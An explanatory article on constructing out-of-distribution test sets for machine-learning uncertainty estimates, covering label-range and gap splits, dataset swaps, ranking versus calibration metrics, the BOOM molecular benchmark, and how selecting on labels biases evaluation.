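# Building out-of-distribution test sets for uncertainty estimates: held-out label ranges and swapped datasets

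## What an out-of-distribution test set is for

An out-of-distribution test set is a collection of examples that differ in a known way from a machine-learning model's training data. Researchers use these sets to check uncertainty estimates, the numbers a model gives with its predictions to indicate how reliable they are. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it shows only how the estimates behave on similar data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a self-driving system that should hand control to the driver when it encounters a scene unlike anything in its training. Checking that it will do so requires testing it on such scenes.

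Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, and anyone building a benchmark has to state how that source differs. Two easy ways to get OOD data are common.

### Withheld counts and house numbers

The first method, a label-range split, works for regression, where the model predicts a number called the target. Suppose a network counts the cells in an image, a task used in a published benchmark of regression uncertainty, and the images hold anywhere from 1 to 200 cells. The builder trains the network only on images with 50 to 150 cells, then tests it on images from the whole range. An image with 190 cells is now OOD, and the builder knows this is because its cell count lies outside the training range. This example is a tail split, which withholds the extremes from training, whereas a gap split withholds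 the middle.

A label-range split differs from an ordinary shortage of data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive models, describes the difference by the region a sample covers. Any finite sample leaves part of the population uncovered, but under ordinary sampling that part shrinks toward nothing as the sample grows. If the sampling process admits only points from a restricted region, a larger sample covers more of that region but nothing outside it. A label-range split restricts the target in this way. If the training set is limited to images with 50 to 150 cells, adding a million more from that range still wouldn't provide any with 190.

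In the second construction, the dataset swap, the builder trains a classifier on one dataset and tests it on another, so no dataset has to be split. For example, the classifier might be trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. It could then be tested on SVHN (Street View House Numbers), whose test set has 26,032 images of digits from house numbers in Google Street View. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no class for a house number, so any label it gives is wrong, and the builder checks whether its confidence in that label is low. Nobody can test a classifier on every input outside its training data, so some dataset has to stand in for the rest. By convention, this is often SVHN for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, for classifiers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

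Class hold-out lies somewhere between the two. The builder trains a model on some classes of a dataset and tests it on the others. Yang and colleagues describe this set-up, for example with training on the first six digits of MNIST and testing on the remaining four.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, three kinds of shift

An uncertainty estimate can be large because the data are noisy or because the model lacks knowledge. Uncertainty from noise is called aleatoric, and more training images would not remove it. For example, when cells overlap in a crowded image, nobody may be able to tell whether there are 148 or 151. Uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge is called epistemic. According to *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (2021), it arises where a finite training set does not determine the right outputs, so it should be small close to the training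 data and larger far from them. An OOD test set checks whether this is true of a model's estimates. A crowded but familiar image can also have high total uncertainty, which is one reason to look at the two parts separately where a method allows it.

We can describe how test data differ from training data using distributions over an input x and its target y. p(x) is the distribution of inputs, p(y) the distribution of targets, p(y|x) the distribution of targets for a given input, and p(x|y) the distribution of inputs for a given target. The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

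| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x) | p(y\|x) | CIFAR-10 photographs with blur added |
| Label | p(y) | p(x\|y) | Cell images in which high counts have become more common |
| Semantic | The classes: p(y) was zero in training for every test class | No training class applies | House numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier |

The conditions for covariate and semantic shift come from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). Label shift changes p(y) and leaves p(x|y) fixed, but unlike covariate shift, it usually changes p(y|x) too. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in training, and a particular blurry photograph is as probable for a cat as for a dog. The right prediction for that photograph is 50% cat. If cats make up 90% of the test data and each class looks the same as before, the right prediction becomes 90% cat. The distribution of inputs also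 changes, because more of the test pictures show cats.

Two papers can report results on "label shift" and have tested quite different things, so readers have to check how each paper defines its terms. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists label shift and covariate shift as separate types, which is close to the usage here. Yang and colleagues use "semantic (label) shift" to mean the arrival of new classes. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), semantic shift means that the relationship between input and target has changed, whether or not p(x) has also changed.

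The cell-counting split changes p(y) drastically, since the withheld counts have probability zero in training. Semantic shift formally meets the same condition. But counts lie on a scale, so a network trained only on counts up to 150 can still correctly output 190, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier has no "house number" class to predict.

Swapping datasets can introduce two kinds of shift at once. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift, a change in the attributes that determine an image's category, and covariate shift, a change in anything else about the image, as independent. It criticizes OOD detection benchmarks for not specifying which shift they are meant to capture. Going from CIFAR-10 to SVHN introduces both, because a house number differs from a cat in category and also in framing and background.

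### Ranking and calibration

An uncertainty estimate can do well on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set in two ways, which papers do not always distinguish. It can rank inputs correctly, giving higher uncertainty to OOD inputs than to in-distribution (ID) ones. It can also be calibrated, meaning that the model's intervals or probabilities remain correct on the OOD data.

Ranking needs an OOD score, a number for each input that should be higher when the input is OOD. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.5, which gives six ID-OOD pairs. The OOD score of 0.5 is higher than all three ID scores, and 0.3 is higher than all but 0.4. Five of the six pairs are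 in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

The name comes from another way to compute the same number. We flag every input that scores at or above a chosen threshold, then record the share of OOD inputs flagged (the true positive rate) and the share of ID inputs flagged (the false positive rate). We then lower the threshold and repeat.

| Threshold | Share of OOD inputs flagged | Share of ID inputs flagged |
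|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

These points form a staircase when plotted with the ID share on the horizontal axis. Its height is 1/2 over the first third of the axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6. Yang and colleagues describe the opposite convention, in which the score is a confidence and ID inputs are the positives. Reversing both leaves the AUROC unchanged. It can change the area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary, which therefore has two versions depending on which group counts as positive.

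AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not show that the uncertainties are the right size. It also does not provide a threshold to use in practice.

Calibration concerns whether uncertainty estimates are the right size. For regression, the simplest measure is coverage, the share of test targets that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. If a model's 90% intervals contain 62 of 100 withheld cell counts, its coverage on those images is 62%, and its intervals are too narrow there. Coverage should be reported with the average interval width, since very wide intervals can contain every target.

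Negative log-likelihood puts accuracy and width into one number. It is −log p(y|x), where p is the model's own stated distribution and y is the true target, and lower is better. For a model that states a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it works out as

½ log(2π) + log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

Suppose the network is wrong by 40 cells on a withheld image. If its predicted standard deviation σ is 5, the negative log-likelihood is 34.5, nearly all of it from the squared-error term. If σ is 40, it is only 5.1. On a familiar image where the error is 4 cells, σ = 5 scores better, with 2.8 compared to 4.6 for σ = 40. The measure therefore penalises overconfidence much more than unnecessary caution.

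Uncertainty estimates can rank images well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose one model predicts σ = 5 on every ID image and σ = 6 on every OOD image, and its predictions on the OOD images are all off by 40 cells. With σ as the OOD score, its AUROC is 1.0. But its 90% intervals on the OOD images extend only about 10 cells either side of the prediction, so their coverage is zero. Suppose a second model makes the same errors but predicts σ = 60 on every image. Its intervals extend about 99 cells either side and contain every OOD target, but its scores are all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Comparing the two models by AUROC alone would therefore favor the first.

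Four methods come up again and again in these tests.

- A Gaussian regression model outputs a mean and a variance for each input, usually after training to minimise the negative log-likelihood above.
- A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points, whose disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.
- Conformal prediction sets the width of a model's intervals from its errors on extra labelled data, and guarantees average coverage so long as the test data come from the same distribution as those extra data.
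- Maximum softmax probability is the largest of the class probabilities that a classifier outputs, max over c of p(y = c|x), and a low value counts as a sign of OOD input.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that maximum softmax probability, though simple, remains highly competitive even on the more sophisticated benchmarks. The probability is higher for confident predictions, so flipping its sign gives an OOD score in the sense used here.

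A test set can measure calibration only if its examples have right answers that the model could give. The withheld cell images do, so a label-range split can test both ranking and calibration. Under semantic shift a classifier has, as Li and colleagues put it, "no hope of reaching a correct label". There is no true class whose probability one could check, so testing a CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN can measure only ranking. To measure a classifier's calibration under shift, the test images must belong to the classes the model was trained on. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) uses CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts, and compares methods on the clean images and at corruption levels 1, 3 and 5. It also uses product reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews, and measures both accuracy and calibration error, the gap between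 a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

### Why "different" is too weak a definition

The plainest definition of OOD, used in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, is that the joint distribution of the test data differs from that of the training data. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, call this difference-in-distribution. They criticise it because the term is ambiguous and people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

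A test set can meet the definition of OOD without calling for higher uncertainty estimates. If the share of cats in a test set rises from 50% to 52%, the set is OOD, though each picture is as similar to the training data as before. A test set is also OOD if the training inputs come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the test inputs come from one with the same mean and standard deviation 0.1. The test inputs then fall near the middle of the training data, where the model has the most data and a good uncertainty estimate should be low. The notes *Dataset Shifts* require the difference to exceed the randomness of the sample, which is sensible but rules out neither example. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, had already questioned the practical relevance of treating one dataset as OOD for another. They argued that the cases of practical interest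 are differences in meaning within a context the researcher specifies.

Farquhar and Gal distinguish four kinds of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Going by the names, a transformed distribution is existing data that has been altered, such as CIFAR-10-C. A related distribution comes from a similar source, as with the new reviewers. A complement distribution contains what the training distribution leaves out, and a synthetic one is made artificially for the test. On this reading, the categories overlap. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark for medical tables, multiplies a single feature by 10, 100 or 1,000 and calls the result synthesized OOD, though it fits the transformed category equally well.

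SVHN is best classed as a complement distribution for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, because house numbers belong to none of the classes it learned. For a model trained on MNIST, which also consists of digits, SVHN is a related distribution, and the model could in principle label every image correctly. The label-range split is a narrower kind of complement, because the held-out images come from the same population as the training images and differ only in cell count. Doing well on images with 190 cells therefore doesn't show that a method would do well on images from a different microscope.

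Out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets also vary in difficulty. Researchers call OOD data near when they closely resemble the training data and far when they hardly resemble them. *Unmasking the Chameleons* counts a split of one dataset by a feature such as age or sex as near OOD, and a wholly different dataset as far OOD, because the latter appears easier to detect. Label-range splits would mostly count as near by that standard, though an image with 151 cells is clearly nearer to the training data than one with 200.

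Farquhar and Gal also provide a template researchers can use to describe the scope of the shift they consider. For the cell-counting split, the builder need only state which counts they withheld, that the images otherwise share a source, and that the results concern only unseen counts. For a swap, the builder would have to name both datasets, say whether they share any classes, and list their other differences. That list is the hard part, because separately collected datasets differ in many ways that nobody chose.

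## How to hold out a range of labels

A label-range split takes only a few lines of code, but many mistakes come from doing the steps in the wrong order. Suppose we have 10,000 labelled images for the cell-counting network, spread evenly over counts from 1 to 200.

### The procedure

We choose which labels to hold out before training. The held-out labels must cover enough images to measure error or coverage, and enough images must remain for training. Keeping counts from 50 to 150 leaves 5,050 images for training and holds out 4,950.

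Setting the boundary at a fixed value, such as 150, is safer than setting it at a percentage of the sorted labels, because rows with tied labels then all fall on the same side. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 114 tables whose targets come from small programs based on maths problems, sorted the rows by target and withheld the top 20%. In samples of 128 rows from the 100 tables based on school-level problems, 96.2% of the withheld rows had a target above every training target. The rest tied with the largest training target, and which of the tied rows went into the test set depended on the version of the numerical library.

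Next we remove the withheld range from all data used before the final test: the training set, the validation set (used to choose settings and decide when to stop training) and, for conformal prediction, the extra labelled data that set the interval widths. If withheld examples leak into training, the test may no longer be out-of-distribution (OOD). In *BOOM*, a benchmark for predicting the properties of molecules, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) deliberately put some withheld molecules back into training and tested on 5,000 others. The error fell for seven of eight properties, and they concluded that a few thousand such molecules can effectively turn an OOD region into an in-distribution one.

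We randomly draw 10% of the 5,050 in-range images (505) as the ID test set, use a tenth of the rest (455) for validation, and train on the remaining 4,090. Without the ID test set, an error of 12 cells on the withheld images would be hard to interpret, since the network might be just as wrong on familiar counts. Another useful comparison is a second network trained on 4,090 images from the full range and tested on unseen images with high counts. If it does badly too, the main problem is that crowded images are hard, rather than that they were withheld.

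Targets usually need rescaling, and the constants must come from the training labels alone. Cheng and colleagues standardised inputs and targets with training statistics only. Our training counts have a mean of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 29, so an image with 190 cells has a scaled target of about 3.1. The standard deviation of all 10,000 labels is about 58, which would put the same image at only 1.6. Using the full set's statistics leaks information about the held-out labels. This may do little harm if the network's output is unbounded, but it does more if the last layer is a sigmoid, which can only output values between 0 and 1. Scaling by the full range of 1 to 200 turns a count of 190 into 0.95, which the network can output, while scaling by the training range turns it into 1.4, which is out of reach. The predicted standard deviations need converting back into cells before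 anyone computes coverage.

Finally, we decide what the test set contains. Error and coverage are clearest when measured on the withheld images alone, but AUROC also needs ID images, as does any claim about how the network would perform in use, where both kinds arrive mixed. Results pooled over both kinds depend on the mixture. If a network's coverage is 90% on ID images and 40% on withheld ones, its pooled coverage is 65% on a test set with equal numbers of each and 85% on one with nine ID images for every withheld image. We should therefore test on the full range but report results for the withheld part separately.

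### Which labels to withhold

A one-sided threshold withholds all examples with labels above, or below, a single value. It is the simplest choice and the right one when only one extreme matters, as with the strength of an alloy.

Withholding both tails of the label range tests the network above and below the training labels. A network that fails on crowded images may do well on nearly empty ones, so the results for each tail should be reported separately.

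In a gap split, the network might train on counts of 1 to 79 and 121 to 200, with 80 to 120 withheld. The withheld counts lie between values the network has learned to output, so even a model that can't exceed its training range can predict them. The gap is therefore a good test of whether uncertainty rises where data are missing, because the result doesn't depend on whether the model can extrapolate. Coverage is a fairer measure than AUROC here, because the network may interpolate well. Low uncertainty in the gap would then be correct, but AUROC would penalise the network for it.

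The fourth option withholds whichever labels are rarest. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each of the n labels and adds the bumps up:

p̂(y) = (1 / nh) Σᵢ K((y − yᵢ) / h), with K(u) = exp(−u²/2) / √(2π).

K is the Gaussian kernel, and the bandwidth h sets how wide each bump is. The builder computes p̂ at every label and withholds the examples with the lowest p̂. Antoniuk and colleagues chose this method because it needs no hand-picked cut-offs and works for distributions with several peaks. But the bandwidth can determine which kind of split results. The seven labels 0, 1, 1, 5, 9, 9 and 10 are an example.

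| Label | Density with h = 1 | Density with h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0.126 | 0.047 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.149 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.058 |

With the narrow bandwidth, the rarest label is 5, and withholding it makes a gap split, while with the wide bandwidth the rarest labels are 0 and 10, and withholding them makes a tail split. On skewed data, nearly all the withheld examples may come from one side. Anyone using this method should state the bandwidth in the paper and plot the withheld labels before describing the test as extrapolation.

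Rare labels may also cluster together. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) describes a split of materials data that takes the 500 examples with the lowest label density, groups them into 50 clusters and picks one example from each. This spreads the test set more evenly across the rare values but leaves only 50 examples. If a model's true coverage were 90%, the measured coverage would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

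### BOOM: from 10,206 molecules to a test set

One of BOOM's two datasets contains 10,206 small organic molecules that chemists have made. It lists each molecule's density and heat of formation, calculated with density functional theory, a standard approximation in quantum chemistry. To build the density task, Antoniuk and colleagues fitted a Gaussian kernel density estimate to the molecules' densities and held out the 1,000 molecules with the lowest estimated probability. If the distribution has a single peak, these molecules come from its tails.

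That left 9,206 molecules. The team randomly chose 5% as the ID test set, which is about 460 molecules if the 5% refers to those remaining and 510 if it refers to the whole collection. The other 8,700 or so were for training, though the team generally held back a tenth of them to choose settings. The heat-of-formation task repeats the procedure with its own labels, so a molecule can be OOD for one property and ID for the other. Eight more tasks use QM9, a collection of 133,885 molecules. In these tasks, the 10% with the lowest density estimates form the OOD set and a random 10% form the ID test set.

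Antoniuk and colleagues ran 15 models on the ten tasks, three times each. No model did well on all ten, and even the best had an average OOD error 3 times its ID error. Results varied widely around this average. For example, GotenNet, a network that works from a molecule's three-dimensional structure, had the lowest OOD error on seven tasks.

| Property | R² on ID test | Binned R² on OOD test | OOD error ÷ ID error |
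|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.2 |
| Density | 0.992 | 0.947 | 5.1 |
| HOMO-LUMO gap (an energy difference between two electron orbitals) | 0.978 | 0.026 | 2.6 |

Errors here are root-mean-square errors, and binned R² measures how well predictions follow the true values within each tail. The worst property depends on which measure is used. On density, GotenNet ranks the withheld molecules well, but its error is five times the usual. On the HOMO-LUMO gap, the error grows less, but the predictions within a tail are almost unrelated to the true values. Reporting only one of these columns would therefore be misleading.

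The typical failure is easy to see in a parity plot, which shows predicted values against true ones. A perfect model gives a straight diagonal. The great majority of models that did badly on the withheld molecules gave an S-shaped curve, which is diagonal in the middle and flattens at both ends. These models separated the extreme molecules from the rest but did not predict values beyond the training range. In the cell-counting example, such a network would predict about 150 for images with 170, 180 or 190 cells.

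Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large collection of other molecules, did not fix this. Antoniuk and colleagues compared three chemical language models with and without pretraining on filling in hidden parts of a molecule's written formula. Pretraining cut the average ID error by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for Regression Transformer, but hardly changed the average OOD error. Binned R² on the OOD sets fell by 39% for ChemBERTa and 53% for MoLFormer. A team that used only an ordinary test set would therefore have seen a clear improvement.

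They also pretrained a different network, Chemprop, on one QM9 property and then trained it on another. OOD error fell when the two properties were strongly correlated and rose when their correlation was below 0.35. The pretraining covered all of QM9, including the molecules withheld later. With a strongly correlated property, the network has therefore already been trained on a close proxy for the withheld labels, so I would not count the gain as extrapolation.

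BOOM measures the accuracy of a model's predictions but doesn't evaluate its uncertainty estimates. A model whose error triples on the withheld molecules could still be well calibrated if its intervals became three times as wide, and BOOM's scores would not show this. The splits can be used to test uncertainty estimates, but the builder has to add intervals or predicted standard deviations and score those.

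### Why two tails inflate R²

R² compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant prediction equal to the mean of the test targets. When the test set consists of two distant tails, that mean lies in the empty middle, far from every target. The constant prediction then has large errors, so almost any model looks good by comparison.

Here are six withheld images and the output of a network with an S-shaped parity plot.

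| | Low tail | | | High tail | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 10 | 20 | 30 | 170 | 180 | 190 |
| Predicted count | 52 | 46 | 52 | 148 | 154 | 148 |

The mean of the true counts is 100, and the squared distances from it add up to 38,800. The network's squared errors add up to 5,848. Pooled R² is 1 − 5,848/38,800, or about 0.85, which looks like a good fit even though the network is wrong by at least 22 cells on every image.

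Within the low tail, the mean label is 20 and the labels' squared distances from it add up to 200, while the network's squared errors add up to 2,924. R² there is 1 − 2,924/200, or about −13.6. The high tail mirrors the low one and has the same R². Binned R² is the average of the two tails' R² values, so it is also about −13.6.

Some papers use "R²" for the squared correlation between predictions and targets, which can't be negative. By that definition, the pooled value is 0.99 and the binned value is 0, because the predictions within each tail are unrelated to the true counts. BOOM's tabulated OOD values never fall below zero, even for models that fail badly, which suggests that they are squared correlations. A squared correlation ignores constant offsets. A network that predicted 51, 52 and 53 for images with 10, 20 and 30 cells would score a perfect 1 in that tail. Binned R² should therefore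 be reported with the error, as in BOOM. If a group of labels in the middle of the range was held out using a density estimate, it should have its own bin.

### Design mistakes

Withheld labels usually end up in the validation set because the code first splits all 10,000 images at random into training, validation and test sets, then filters the high and low counts out of the training set only. The code runs without an error, but training now stops when the network does best on a mixture that includes images with 190 cells, and any calibration step fits its intervals to those images too. One line of code can check for this by printing the smallest and largest label in every set except the final test set.

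Tuning on the OOD test set is harder to spot in a paper, because the authors may describe it as ordinary hyperparameter search. Suppose 50 settings each have a true error of 10 cells, and their measured errors vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the 50 will average about 8.9, so the builder can report an 11% improvement that does not exist. Antoniuk and colleagues openly ran this kind of search to find out how much tuning could help. They trained Chemprop with 50 random settings and kept the one with the lowest OOD test error for each property. Error fell by 60% for density, 50% for zero-point vibrational energy and 23% for heat of formation. These reductions are a reasonable rough ceiling, but a chemist with new molecules shouldn't expect to match them without labels to tune on.

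To choose settings that extrapolate, we can hold out the ends of the training range for validation. If the training set covers counts of 50 to 150, we could train on 60 to 140, choose the settings that do best on 50 to 59 and 141 to 150, retrain on the full range, and evaluate on the real test set once.

The remaining mistake is to overlook that some models cannot predict values above the training range. A random forest predicts averages of training targets, so if it is trained on counts up to 150, its error on an image with a count of 190 is at least 40. A sigmoid scaled to the training range has the same limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) shows the effect in a tree model with this limit, using data from y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise. The training inputs lie between 0 and 1, so y hardly exceeds 6, but the most distant test inputs lie between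 1.3 and 2.0, where y is at least about 7.8.

Cheng and colleagues handled this well by stating that their four tree ensembles could not exceed the largest training target and by adding a baseline that always predicts that target. The baseline's median R² on the withheld rows was −1.67, and the tree ensembles scored between −3.35 and −5.22. They also showed that the test could be passed. PySR, a program that searches for a formula to fit the data, gave the exact answer for 76.1% of withheld rows in the school-level tables after seeing the same 102 training rows. The best of the nine tabular models, TabPFN v2.5, did so for 7.8%. Without such a result, readers could not tell whether the models had failed or the training data did not determine the withheld answers.

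Capped models can stay in a comparison as long as the paper reports the cap. When predictions are capped at 150 cells, an interval centred on the prediction has to extend at least 40 cells upwards to cover a count of 190, so good coverage depends entirely on the interval's width.

### When the construction matches a real need

A label-range split makes most sense when the aim is to find something more extreme than anything on record. Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, studied this problem for materials and molecules. For example, a laboratory with a database of measured materials may want to search a longer list of candidates for those whose stiffness exceeds every known value. Segal and colleagues withheld the 5% of examples with the highest values, took a random 5% of the rest as an ID validation set and trained on what remained. The withheld 5% represent the undiscovered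 candidates that exceed every known value.

Their method predicts a new material's property from a known material and the difference between the two, rather than from the new material alone. On one set of 2,740 calculated bulk moduli (a measure of resistance to compression), its mean OOD error was 47.4 gigapascals, compared with 59.3 for the best of three existing methods. It identified 34% of the withheld materials as OOD, compared with 20%. Its error on ID materials was higher, at 13.1 compared with 8.0. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a search, but the older method would have scored better on an ordinary test set.

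Segal and colleagues report the best OOD error from a search over settings for this group of tasks, which is the tuning mistake described above. They found that the settings had little effect, so the bias is probably small. Small datasets are a bigger worry. Their steel dataset has 312 entries, so the top 5% is about 16 steels, and no method recognised any of them as OOD.

Candidates for a search also come mixed with ordinary materials, and the test has to account for that. Segal and colleagues measured precision on a set with equal numbers of ID and OOD materials, but counted each wrongly chosen ID material 19 times to restore the original ratio of 95 ID to 5 OOD. If a method picks ten materials from the balanced set and eight are OOD, its unweighted precision is 80%, but its weighted precision is 8/(8 + 2 × 19), or about 17%.

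A label-range split is still an imperfect match for real discovery. Antoniuk and colleagues point out that a new molecule can be OOD because its property is extreme or because it contains a chemical substructure missing from the training data. A label-range split is designed to test only the first case, while splits made from the inputs address the second. Extreme labels can also occur without extreme inputs. In the school-level tables that Cheng and colleagues built, 82.3% of withheld rows had every main input within its training range. Where labels come from noisy measurements, some of the examples in the top 5% are there partly by luck.

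## Why selecting on the label distorts the test

A label-range split selects test examples by their labels, which depend partly on chance. Suppose each input x is drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and its label y is x plus noise drawn independently from the same distribution. The builder withholds every example with y above 2, which is 7.9% of them. We calculated all figures for this example from the normal distribution, assuming unlimited training data.

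A forecaster who knew how these data were generated would predict, for every input x, a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation 1. We call this forecaster the oracle. No one who sees only x can give a more accurate distribution, so if the oracle scores badly, the test is at fault.

### What a model learns from the retained examples

If the builder had withheld inputs above 2 instead, the remaining examples would still show the right spread of labels at every input they cover. A cut on the label removes only the high outcomes. At x = 2, half of all labels lie above 2, and the training set contains none of them. With c as the cut-off, the distribution of retained labels is

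p(y | x, retained) = p(y|x) / P(y ≤ c | x) for y ≤ c, and 0 for y > c.

The split has therefore changed both p(y|x) and which inputs appear in the training data. In the example, the mean of the retained labels at x is x − φ(2 − x)/Φ(2 − x), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. A learner that fits the retained data perfectly will predict the values in the last two columns.

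| x | Share of examples retained | Oracle's mean and SD | Ideal learner's mean | Ideal learner's SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0 and 1 | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 84% | 1 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 and 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 16% | 3 and 1 | 1.47 | 0.45 |

The learner becomes more confident as x rises, where the builder wanted it to become less confident. It also gives every withheld label a probability of zero, so its coverage on the withheld examples is zero. It fails because it has learned its training data perfectly. A cruder model, a straight line fitted to the retained examples by ordinary least squares, does better. Its slope is 0.86, and it predicts 1.58 at x = 2, which is still too low but closer to 2.

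Statisticians call this kind of selection truncation and have studied its effect on regression since at least 1958. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020) gives the example of a clinical study of obesity that includes nobody below a certain weight. Truncation differs from censoring, where the inputs stay in the dataset and only the exact label is missing. According to *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026), ordinary least squares gives biased estimates on truncated data.

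Astronomers have the same problem, because their telescopes miss faint objects. Mantz (2019), in *Coping with Selection Effects*, simulated 10,000 galaxy clusters whose log luminosity rises with their log mass, and kept only the 658 with a measured luminosity above a threshold. A fit that ignored the selection was wrong by far more than its stated uncertainty, while a fit that modelled it recovered the true values. Selecting on mass instead would not have distorted the fitted relation if the masses had been measured without error.

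The bias can also affect labels that the builder did not use for the split. At a given mass, the more luminous of Mantz's clusters tended to be hotter, so selecting on luminosity biased the fitted relation between mass and temperature. A network that predicts several properties of a molecule could have the same problem if the builder withholds molecules based on only one of those properties.

Truncated regression corrects the bias by dividing each example's likelihood by P(y ≤ c | x), the probability that the example would be retained. In our example, this would recover the slope of 1 from the retained data alone. But the modeller has to know the cut-off and assume that the noise is still normal above it, where there are no data to check this. If one method in a comparison uses the cut-off and the others don't, the paper should report this.

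### The forecaster's dilemma

The oracle's 90% intervals extend 1.645 either side of x. By construction they cover 90% of all labels, but they cover 92% of the retained labels and only 67% of the withheld ones. A label can exceed 2 because x is high, because the noise is high, or both, so withholding the highest labels also selects for positive noise. In the withheld examples, x and the noise each average 1.32, which gives an average label of 2.64. The oracle's predictions for these examples are therefore 1.32 too low on average, even though it uses the correct distribution of labels for each x.

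Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). When evaluators look only at cases where something extreme happened, forecasters do best by always predicting extremes. In one experiment, the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, and a perfect forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome. A second forecaster always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 6.96 for the second forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

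In our example, even a model that ignores x and always predicts 2.64 has a lower root-mean-square error on the withheld labels than the oracle, 0.56 against 1.52. On all the data, the constant's error is 2.99 and the oracle's is 1.00. The constant does better on the withheld labels because, as *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows, squared error on outcomes above a threshold t is lowest, in expectation, for a forecast of E[Y | Y > t]. This score doesn't count false alarms, because it leaves out the cases where the outcome falls below t.

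The same paper shows how much this can matter with real forecasts. It compares three AI weather models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European weather centre ECMWF, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. HRES generally had the lowest error on the records that occurred. But it also forecast heat records 1.5 times as often as they happened, and 65% of those forecasts were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, forecast them only 0.38 times as often as they happened, with 29% false alarms. On a squared error that emphasises extremes but counts every case, HRES did worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. That score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, so it isn't neutral either. Further analysis suggested that the forecasts contained similar amounts of information about the extremes.

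Even the oracle underpredicts more further into the tail, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a model has failed to extrapolate. The oracle's predictions are too low by an average of 1.32 for labels above 2, 1.75 for labels above 3 and 2.21 for labels above 4. For any given label y, its average prediction is y/2, so its parity plot is much flatter than the diagonal. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument against an earlier claim that AI weather models are structurally unable to forecast beyond historical records. Antoniuk and colleagues attribute the S-shaped plots in their molecular benchmark to models learning shortcuts. That may well be right for calculated labels, which have little noise, but with noisy labels one would first have to rule out the effect of selection.

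Low coverage on the withheld labels is similarly ambiguous, because conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage. Coverage within each class is a stronger requirement, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls label-conditional coverage. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) extends it to ranges of a continuous label, because ordinary conformal intervals tend to cover too few labels where labels are sparse and too many where they are dense. Both works set the interval widths separately for each class or range, using labelled examples from it. A label-range split leaves no such examples for the withheld range, so this correction can't be applied there.

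The safer way to emphasise extremes is to keep every case and change what the score measures. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with a step at the true label. Its threshold-weighted version counts only the part above the cut-off c:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, for z from c upwards.

The weight depends on z, the point where we compare the two curves, and not on the true label y. When the label turns out low, the score therefore penalizes a forecast for putting probability above c. In the experiment by Lerch and colleagues, this score ranked the perfect forecaster first again, at 0.018 compared with 0.575 for the exaggerator. To use it with a label-range split, the builder has to test on retained and withheld examples in their original proportions, or weight them to restore those proportions.

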